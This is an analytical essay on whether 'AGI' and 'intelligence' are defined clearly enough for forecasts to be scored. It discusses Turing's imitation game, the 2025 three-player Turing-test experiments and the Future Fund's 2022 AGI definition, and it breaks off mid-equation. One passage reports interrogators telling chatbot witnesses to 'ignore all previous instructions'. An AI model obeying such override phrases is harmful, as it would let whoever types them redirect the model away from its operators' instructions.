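# Are "intelligence" and "AGI" defined well enough for forecasts about AI to mean anything?

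## What a forecast needs from the words it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with broad ability, roughly at the human level or above, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers, companies, funders and professional forecasters publish dates and probabilities for its arrival, but they disagree about both when it will arrive and what would count as its arrival. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, the science writer George Musser wrote that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential faculties by others.

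Critics conclude from this that forecasts of AGI don't mean anything. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put a 20% probability on AGI by 2043. Suppose that in 2043 machines write most software and prove theorems but cannot run a kitchen or pick up a new job by watching a colleague. One observer says that AGI has arrived, and another says that it obviously has not. If no fact about the machines could settle their disagreement, the forecast ruled nothing out and can never be shown wrong, so the 20% is not the probability of any definite event.

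The complaint is about as old as the predictions. In a 1961 panel discussion, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered several bets on what computers would eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recounts the exchange. More recently, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI attract money and attention partly because they are nearly impossible to verify in the present. Backers of such a broad promise can change the product, rename it and carry on, which is harder with a narrowly defined technology because it can visibly fail. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by leading figures in AI, so it gives a reason for suspicion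 and a mechanism, but it does not establish that every forecast about AGI is of this kind.

Forecasts on other subjects can have the same fault. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at old forecasts on many subjects that reached ten or more years ahead. The first obstacle it lists is that the forecasts were often too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy.

### Credences and scores

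A forecast such as "20% by 2043" expresses a credence, a person's degree of belief that something will happen. People often explain credences in terms of bets. Someone with a credence of 20% regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. The problem is that the ticket is worth something only if the buyer and the seller can tell whether the event has occurred.

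The share of experts who predict an event is different from the probability they assign to it. In a 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% of 67 computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years. The survey does not seem to have asked them how confident they were, so its results can't be converted into a probability.

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, the Brier score (after the meteorologist Glenn Brier) measures how far off it was. Write *p* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the event happened and *o* = 0 if it did not. The score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. For a forecast of 20%:

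- if the event fails to happen, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04;
- if the event happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64;
- if nobody can say whether it happened, *o* has no value and there is no score.

Because the error is squared, forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 0% to look decisive would raise it to 0.20, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25. This gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they know that someone will eventually record the outcome, *o*.

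A score of 0.64 would not prove that the Future Fund had been foolish, since events with a one-in-five chance do happen one time in five. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Of a hundred events given a 20% chance, about twenty should occur. The critics' charge that a single probability "cannot be shown wrong" is therefore true of every single probability, including the chance of rain tomorrow. The problem particular to AGI is that *o* is missing. Daily rain forecasts produce enough scores over time to judge the forecaster, but AGI forecasts have not yet produced any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

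### Three tests of substance

Here, a forecast is substantive if it rules out some futures, someone could score it, and it would change a decision.

Ruling out futures is the least demanding of these. The event must clearly happen in some possible futures and clearly not happen in others, and the probability then measures how likely each group is. Some famous remarks rule out little or nothing. John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford AI project, said in 1977 that the remaining work would take "five to 500 years", which excludes only dates less than five or more than 500 years away. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within a lifetime, which is compatible with their doing so or not.

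Scoring a forecast requires more, as predictions from a 1957 talk by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon show. He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The chess prediction is easy to score because its deadline passed in 1967 and no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. A forecaster who had been certain of it would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The second prediction has no deadline and no procedure for comparing the two ranges of problems. A third prediction, that a computer would write music which critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value, falls between these two. It has a deadline and makes critics the judges, but it doesn't specify which critics or how many.

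A forecast can pass the decision test without being scoreable. Suppose a foundation that has never spent money on AI hears that well-informed people put a 20% chance on AGI within two decades. Its trustees ask what AGI means and get four answers, including machines that do most jobs and machines that outthink the best scientists. If each answer would justify hiring someone to study the matter, the trustees can hire that person now without choosing among them. Sarma and colleagues describe something similar in defence planning, where planners prepare a response to a given attack without waiting to agree on how likely it is.

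But if the foundation must choose between retraining office workers and research on keeping very capable machines under human control, the four meanings favor different choices, and the loose word doesn't help it decide. Sarma and colleagues raise a further problem, which better definitions would not solve. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance tells a decision-maker little about whether any particular action would change that chance. It is also easy to influence decisions. The promises that Belsunces Gonçalves attacks change a great many, especially investors', and he argues that they do so while escaping every check. So the third test has to be whether the forecast would influence someone who understood how little or how much it claimed.

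A forecast can also be precise enough to score without being useful. Some early AI researchers believed that building a successful chess program would mean reaching the core of human intellect. If they had been right, Simon's chess forecast would have been important as well as precise, but chess programs turned out to be good only at chess.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

"AGI has no settled meaning" covers several complaints, and they call for different repairs.

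A word is vague when it has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases between them. "Bald" is the usual example. No exact number of hairs marks the boundary, but "he will be bald by sixty" is plainly true if he has no hair at sixty and plainly false if he has a full head of it. The vagueness matters only if he ends up in between. Suppose a friend gives a 20% chance that he will be clearly bald at sixty, a 10% chance that he will be a borderline case and a 70% chance that he will clearly not be bald. The probability of "bald by sixty" is then between 20% and 30%, depending on how one counts a borderline case, so the forecast is imprecise but still quite informative.

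One such case dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. "Far surpass" is vague, but the forecast could still be scored because no machine was anywhere near the borderline in 2000. Good's probability was above 50%, so his Brier score was worse than 0.25.

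The critics can reasonably reply that baldness progresses along a single scale, whereas machines advance on many scales at once and very unevenly. The borderline region for AGI might therefore be enormous, and the world might spend decades in it. If a forecaster gave 5% to "clearly AGI by 2043", 60% to "arguable" and 35% to "clearly not", the probability of AGI by 2043 could be anywhere from 5% to 65%, depending on how the arguable cases were counted, and the critics would be nearly right. Vagueness ruins a forecast when most of the probability sits on the borderline. Whether it does depends on how the forecaster expects the technology to develop, which a dictionary definition cannot settle.

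Ambiguity is a different defect, in which a word has several separate meanings, each of which may be quite precise. "The bank will be under water by spring" could be about a riverside or a lender in financial trouble, and asking the speaker which one they mean clears it up. Some of the confusion over AGI is of this kind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability, while others mean something with a soul or consciousness. If two people with those different meanings in mind both write down "20% by 2043", they are forecasting different events.

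Asking "which do you mean?" does not end an argument over a contested word. A divorcing couple may both want a fair settlement and know every figure in the accounts. The wife thinks fairness means an equal split, and the husband thinks it means that each keeps what each earned. Neither will accept that they are merely using one word for two things, because each claims to be right about what fairness is. The term AGI has become contested in the same way. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI came with the first large language models, since a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early figure in the AGI movement, denies that today's systems are general at all, arguing that a truly intelligent machine would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. They know much the same facts about the machines, but they are fighting over the right to the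 word, which brings a good deal of prestige and money.

A forecaster cannot settle what "AGI" should mean, and doesn't need to. They can state what they mean by it and let others define it differently. Similarly, the couple's lawyer can forecast that "the wife will receive at least half the value of the house", which both spouses can check whether or not they think it is fair.

### How the words arrived

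None of the older terms was coined to name an event to forecast. "Artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (August 1955) asked for support for ten men to work at Dartmouth College for a summer. One of their aims was to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". That phrase was good enough for a research programme, but it would be useless for deciding whether a forecast had come true, because the set of problems reserved for humans shrinks with each success.

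Later researchers made predictions without choosing their words carefully. The most quoted prediction is Simon's, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. On a plain reading, the prediction failed by either deadline.

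Simon went on to say that people would keep jobs where they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work at which they were least inferior to machines, even if machines could do all of it. He expected this to include work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level AI. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, goes further and finds that the predictions in the 1960 essay hold up remarkably well. The essay is either a notorious failure or fairly shrewd economics, depending on whether "capable of any work" refers to what machines can do or to what employers will use them for.

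The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, out of worry that new technologies would set off an arms race. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines the term as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They do not have to be conscious. The part about replacing people provides most of a usable test, but a system could pass it without matching the brain in complexity and speed, or match the brain and still fail it.

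Hardly anyone noticed the first use of the term "AGI", and it spread from a second source, which Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, and philosophers already used "Strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without great enthusiasm. He concedes that no real system is ever totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined. Those faults are serious in a unit of measurement, but they did no harm in a book title or in a name for researchers to rally around when building thinking machines was unfashionable.

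In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) argued that what machines can do matters more than how they do it when weighing risks and benefits. He also warned that earlier forecasters might have had "radically different things" in mind, so nobody could safely pool their dates. Survey designers turned to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The word "every" sets a clear threshold, but it also makes the date of HLMI depend on the machines' weakest skill. Muehlhauser pointed out that by the time a machine reaches the human level at the last occupation, it will probably be far beyond people at many or most of the others.

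The other replacement, transformative AI, is defined by its effect on the world instead of by a list of tasks. The effect must be very large, usually on the scale of the industrial revolution, and how the AI works internally doesn't matter. A forecaster who uses the term can ignore the disagreement between Bach and Agüera y Arcas, but has to say how large an effect would be enough and who would measure it.

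## Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?" and how his forecast turned out

A forecaster who cannot settle what a word means can drop it and forecast something else. In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, and forecast how well machines would do on it by about 2000. That date has passed and other people have since run the test, so anyone can now check his forecast, which is rare for a forecast about machine intelligence.

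### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Turing had already explained his trouble with the word "intelligence" in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence".

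Two people can therefore watch the same machine and disagree about whether it is intelligent. A child who keeps losing to a computer at noughts and crosses may think the program is clever, while the programmer who wrote its dozen rules does not, although they agree about every move it made. If Turing was right, a forecast that machines "will be intelligent" by some date is partly a forecast about the people who will judge them. Those people may be so used to the machines that they don't call them intelligent, even though their grandparents would have.

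The report then describes a small chess experiment. Somebody writes out rules for choosing moves, and a person with pencil and paper follows them without using judgement. Turing called this a "paper machine". A judge plays chess against the paper machine and an ordinary human player, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the judge might find this quite difficult, and said he had done an experiment of roughly this kind.

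The judge doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He goes by his impressions, as people do when they call something intelligent, but he has to say which opponent was the human, and the organisers know whether he is right. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on how often the judge was right.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, extended this experiment from chess to conversation. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms by how people normally use them, because the question would then have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

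Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he described his substitute as closely related to it and admitted that he could not abandon the original altogether, because people would disagree about whether the substitution was appropriate. He then answered people who deny that machines can think, starting with the theologians.

The substitute is a party game with three players, which he called the imitation game:

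1. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y.
2. C puts questions to both of them. They type their answers, so that their voices give nothing away.
3. A tries to make C get the identification wrong. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.
4. C says which of them is the man and which is the woman.
5. A machine now takes A's part. Does C go wrong as often as before?

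Later in the paper Turing gave B's part to a man, and commentators still argue about whether he wanted the machine to imitate a woman or simply a human being. In the version most people now call the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

Turing's sample questions show how much the game can cover. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the mistake, but he may well have included it deliberately, since a machine would pass for a person more easily if it were slow at arithmetic and sometimes wrong.

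Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his poor arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play well. Success in the game would therefore be some evidence that a machine thinks, but failure would prove very little, and a forecast about the game leaves out any machine that thinks in an inhuman way.

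Many writers have called the imitation game an operational definition of thinking, meaning one that specifies a procedure for deciding whether the word applies. Turing rejected this description in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion with Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson that the BBC recorded in January of that year. "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," he said. If he had to, he could probably say no more than that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. He proposed calling machines that passed his test "Grade A" machines, to avoid begging the question. Some listeners complained to the BBC that he hadn't defined thinking, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum.

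This matters to a forecaster because a definition is much harder to defend than a substitute. If Turing had defined thinking as success in the game, he would have had to show that every machine that succeeds really thinks, whereas he only had to persuade people that the new question was worth asking. He told BBC listeners that it was not the same question as whether machines think, but seemed near enough for the purpose and raised much the same difficulties.

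### Two forecasts for the year 2000

Turing made two forecasts in the 1950 paper. The first was that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time.

Turing forecast that machines would fool people in three games out of ten. Interrogators would still be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. Later writers have often used his 70% as the pass mark for the test, but Turing set a tougher standard when he described the game, requiring the machine to cause as many mistakes as the man did.

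The forecast ruled out many futures, including the one that happened, in which no program was known to play that well by 2000. It can also nearly be scored, because Turing gave a duration, a threshold and an approximate date, which is far more than Simon gave with his "visible future". But he didn't say who counts as an average interrogator, or who the human player should be. He also wrote that such a program would be *possible*, so a defender could argue that it was possible in 2000 and nobody had thought of it. On the usual reading, somebody had to have written one by then, so he was wrong. He attached no probability to the forecast. If "I believe" meant 80%, his Brier score for the year 2000 is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

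In 1950, the forecast would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to fund research on getting computers to handle language. Turing defended conjectures as a source of useful lines of research, as long as people don't present them as proved facts.

His second forecast was about the word "think", which he had just dropped from his question. He believed that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast is consistent with his warning against using a poll to decide whether machines think, because a poll can still show how people use the word.

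Turing didn't describe a poll that could settle this forecast. It would be wrong if educated people routinely objected to talk of machines thinking, but he didn't say which people, or what proportion of them would have to stop objecting. He also didn't separate serious uses of the word from casual ones. Someone waiting for a slow laptop may say "it's thinking" and nobody will contradict them, but a philosopher who said the same in a lecture could expect an argument. Two observers could therefore score the forecast differently, depending on which uses they counted. The forecast is also of little use for making decisions. A government that wanted to know whether the public would accept machines as judges or doctors would learn more by asking about that directly.

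Turing made a third, often overlooked forecast in the 1952 discussion. Newman asked when a machine might stand a chance in the game with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would take at least 100 years. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, concludes that Turing never predicted that a machine would pass his test around 2000. The 100-year forecast is compatible with his forecast that a machine would fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes, because that is much easier than withstanding questions of any kind for as long as the interrogator likes.

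### The experiment of 2025

Claims that a machine had passed Turing's test began long before the experiments most directly relevant to his numbers. BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* dates the first success to a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London. The program, "Eugene Goostman", pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused gaps in its English and knowledge. IEEE Spectrum denies that it passed, though Turing did allow the machine "all sorts of tricks", and the article lists playing a foreigner as a fair one.

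Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of tests on large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Their first two studies used a simpler version of Turing's game, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and judges whether it is a human or a machine. They ran the game on a public website for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). With the best set of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for real people. They repeated the game as a controlled experiment for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of its games and people in 67%.

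Turing noticed a weakness in the simpler game in 1952, when he described a version in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness. Jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without thinking properly. An interrogator who questions two witnesses, exactly one of them human, can't do this, and can also compare the machine directly with a person. The difference between the two games seems large, since other researchers who ran the three-player game with older language models found that interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

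Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, therefore went back to three players. They recruited 126 psychology students from their own university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, some as the interrogator and some as the human witness. The interrogator questioned a person and a machine in separate chat windows for up to five minutes, then gave a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages to imitate reading and typing. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, and a typical game lasted a little over four minutes and contained eight messages.

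The machine was one of four systems. Two were the models under test, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The others were GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by simple rules. ELIZA was included as a check, because interrogators who were guessing or not paying attention would have taken it for the human about half the time.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. The short set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The long set added a persona: a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is rather introverted, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. The researchers had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

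With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced the interrogator that it was the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen report results as the machine's win rate. Turing forecast how often the interrogator would be right, which is 100% minus the win rate. He predicted 70% or lower, and interrogators were right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5. The table gives every result on Turing's measure.

| Machine player | Interrogator right, Prolific | Interrogator right, students |
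|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 24.5% | 30.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 35.3% | 54.6% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 57.9% | 72.3% |
| ELIZA | 72.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 74.6% | 83.3% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat Turing's 70% figure by about 40 percentage points in both groups. Interrogators did worse than chance, picking the machine as the human more often than they picked the actual human. That result meets Turing's forecast under any reasonable reading of "average interrogator". Without the persona, the reading matters, because the Prolific workers identified both models correctly less than 70% of the time and the students did so more than 70% of the time. The students may have had an advantage because they could ask each other about shared slang and local knowledge. The vagueness of "average interrogator" is therefore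 a problem only when the result is close to 70%.

ELIZA's score is more awkward for the forecast. This program from the 1960s fooled 20 of the 73 interrogators among the Prolific workers, and it would have met Turing's figure if it had fooled two more. Some interrogators were careless, but many judged ELIZA human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators in 2000 would not have had ChatGPT in mind and might have judged ELIZA differently. Turing's 70% threshold is evidently not very demanding, and how demanding it is depends on what interrogators are used to, much as his 1948 remarks would suggest.

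Success that depends on a written persona clearly still counts towards Turing's forecast. He predicted what people would be able to program a computer to do, and writing good instructions for a language model is a way of programming it. A sceptic might credit the people who wrote the persona instead of the model, but Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since programmers are also responsible for what ELIZA does.

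### How late the forecast came true

Going by the three-player experiment, Turing's forecast came true after about 75 years instead of the 50 he expected. A more lenient reader might accept the one-witness games, in which interrogators were right about GPT-4 roughly half the time and about people two-thirds of the time. If half the witnesses had been human, overall accuracy would have been a little under 60%, and the forecast would have come true in 2023.

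If the storage figure is part of Turing's forecast, nothing in the 2025 experiment fulfils it. Turing measured storage in binary digits, so his 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a home computer in 2000. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models tested, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Storing each in the usual 16 bits takes about 6.5 trillion bits, some 6,500 times what Turing allowed. He was about right on the size of the computers people would have, but much too optimistic about what they could do with them.

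Turing's 1952 forecast of "at least 100 years" is harder to score. The interrogators in the 2025 experiment could type whatever they liked, and some tried absurd remarks or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But they had only five minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters. If their game counts as "no questions barred", Turing was at least 27 years too pessimistic, but if it doesn't, he may yet be right. We can't tell from the experiment which reading is correct, because his forecast set no time limit for the questioning and no threshold for success.

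### The argument about intelligence went on

Turing had hoped that the game would reveal intellectual ability. The interrogators of 2025 made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation far more often than its knowledge. Ignorance was among the better signs that a witness was human, and the successful persona had instructions not to show much general knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that a lack of intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human in 1950 but no longer does. They argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the machine's success, because it has to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair point about the quality of the imitation, but it doesn't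 show that the test measures reasoning.

An older objection applies even to a much longer and more searching conversation. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length, all written in advance by a team of programmers. After each message from the interrogator, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It could converse as well as the programmers did, but in Block's view it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

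Turing and Newman had discussed a machine of this sort in 1952 and said the search might take it "thousands of millions of years". A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an interrogator has a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, which is surely too low. A conversation of four turns then needs 1,000⁴ = 10¹² stored paths, a large but conceivable number. Sixty turns need 10¹⁸⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

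Block answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine. If intelligence means passing the test, then a single imaginable case of passing without intelligence would refute the definition. I can find no reply to this for someone who defines intelligence by the test, but Turing had declined to do so.

The objection doesn't affect Turing's forecast. If somebody had built Block's machine in 2000 and it had fooled three interrogators in ten, the forecast would have come true, however the machine produced its answers.

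The 2025 result did not end the dispute over whether machines can think. Jones and Bergen still treat the intelligence of language models as an open question that no single test could settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes the same pattern in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of a leading model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as intelligence. Aguilera Briones attributes this to "intelligent" being partly a term of praise. Rival definitions therefore carry different views of which achievements deserve it, and more evidence about machines may not reconcile them. The dispute is also evidence against Turing's second forecast, at least among specialists, who can still expect to be contradicted if they say that machines think.

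A reader in 1950 could tell from Turing's first forecast what he expected to see and by when, and a reader today can tell how far off his date was. A critic could still say that the substitution failed, since people wanted to know about thinking and learned about five-minute chats. But the event he forecast matters in practice, however intelligence is defined. For instance, a bank that checks its customers' identity by text chat has good reason to care whether a machine can pass for a person.

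A forecast about a substitute question can come true even if whatever made the original question important does not. If the Future Fund had assigned its 20% probability to machines reaching Turing's threshold by 2043, instead of to AGI, the experiment of March 2025 would have settled the question 18 years early. The fund could have scored its forecast clearly, but it would still have been waiting to find out whether machines could do most of the world's work.

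## The Future Fund's definition of AGI by its economic effects

The Future Fund was deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and wanted to know whether AI would transform the world, so it defined AGI by the size of that transformation. Knowing whether a machine could pass for human in a five-minute chat would not have helped much with the decision.

### The prize of September 2022

*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Future Fund, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for writing that would change the fund's mind about AI. The fund posted it on 23 September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI was one of the fund's top priorities, but its staff thought that outsiders had not scrutinised the judgement calls behind that priority nearly enough. They thought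 it was "really possible" that AI was a misguided sideshow, or that it deserved even more of their attention. They also wanted to test whether large prizes were a good way for a foundation to gain knowledge.

Entrants could argue about three propositions. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's, and his colleagues at the fund did not necessarily share them.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
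|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | (no such prize) |
| If AGI comes by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund promised smaller prizes for the entries that informed it most, even if they didn't move any of its estimates past a threshold. A panel of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, would read some entries independently and could recommend a prize for one the fund had passed over.

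The fund would pay for changes to its own probabilities, so the contest could be judged without waiting until 2043 or having a procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived. But entrants had to know which event the 20% referred to, since an argument that one kind of AGI is unlikely may not apply to another.

Beckstead called his numbers "fair betting odds" and didn't claim that they came from detailed models with strong statistical support. One commenter objected that nobody could collect on a bet if AGI killed everyone, and that money might lose much of its value even if people survived. Beckstead agreed that readers should imagine the bettor as something like an observer outside this world. He also confirmed that the dates were unconditional, meaning that they already allowed for the chance that a war, a new law or deliberate caution would hold the technology back.

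His probabilities for the two dates are consistent. He described his distribution as roughly a trapezoid, with AGI about twice as likely to arrive in a year near the start of the period as in a year near 2100. If the chance of AGI starts at about 1.04% a year in late 2022 and falls linearly to half that in 2100, the total is 60% by 2100 and just under 20% by January 2043.

The contest ended before its 23 December deadline. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement warning entrants that they would very probably not receive any prizes.

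### What would count as AGI

Beckstead answered the question "What do you mean by AGI?" by describing an imaginary world in which, for any human who can do any job, a computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. Different programs could do different jobs, so one could do the accounts and another could drive the lorries. Some companies would have only AI managers and AI workers.

He then asked how large an economic transformation would follow in the imaginary world, and guessed that it would be "pretty large". AGI would count as developed once AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". Without this step, he would have defined AGI by ability and price, much as surveys of AI researchers do. Observers could then have checked the definition job by job, and a single job that no program could do would have shown that AGI had not arrived.

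The imaginary world therefore only sets a threshold, and the real world doesn't have to resemble it. Let *F* be the size of the transformation that would follow if cheap AI could replace all human labour, and *T* the size of the transformation AI actually brings about. AGI has arrived when *T* ≥ *F*.

AI could meet this definition without being able to do every job. Beckstead gave emotional support as an example of work that might remain for people. If therapists and hospice nurses kept their jobs while AI took over most others, the transformation could still be large enough to qualify.

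His other example was PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", a term used by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for AI that can do essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology. Such AI might be bad at waiting on tables, but if it did a century's worth of research in five years, the new medicines, materials and machines could change the world far more than cheap waiters would. Beckstead thought PASTA would probably count as AGI, but he called this an empirical question because it depends on how much the faster research would change the world.

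Both PASTA and Beckstead's AGI are versions of transformative AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use that term for AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Historians disagree about how to measure the industrial revolution, but they have records of wages, output and population from before and after it, while there are no records from a world in which software does every job for $25 an hour.

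Beckstead also warned entrants not to tie their verdict to any one statistic, especially gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year. If AI gave everyone excellent medical and legal advice for almost nothing, people would be much better off, but they would spend less on doctors and lawyers, and measured output might fall. He asked entrants to think about "the overall level of weirdness" instead. This avoids relying on a misleading statistic, but weirdness has no unit of measurement, so two observers who disagree about it in 2043 will have no figure to settle the question.

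Finally, if AI caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's potential, that would automatically count as AGI, because there would be no economic growth to measure after extinction. Counting such catastrophes as AGI by definition affects the 15% in the third proposition. On 1 November, a commenter writing as finnhambly asked the Future Fund whether someone would have developed AGI if a person used AI to design a synthetic virus that they could not have designed without it, and the virus wiped out humanity.

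Beckstead said no, and admitted that he hadn't expressed the point perfectly. He would probably say yes if the AI had formed the intention itself and then developed and released the virus without human direction, even if it couldn't yet produce as much as full automation would. Everyone dies in both cases, so his answer depends on how the AI behaved, and the definition is not purely about effects.

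### Evidence from interest rates

This definition appeals mainly because it describes what a funder is worried about. A foundation that wants to prepare for economic upheaval, or for losing control of powerful machines, has little use for a forecast that machines will be "general". The definition also brings in evidence that would be irrelevant to a definition by ability. If AI is about to transform the economy, some signs of it ought to appear in current prices, whereas a program that matched people at everything would change nothing outside its laboratory if it were never used.

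Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for such a sign in an essay for the contest that Open Philanthropy later held in place of the prize. The EMH in their title is the efficient market hypothesis, the view that market prices already reflect what investors know. They examined long-term real interest rates, which are the rates that lenders earn after inflation. In its simplest form, their argument rests on a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

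*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

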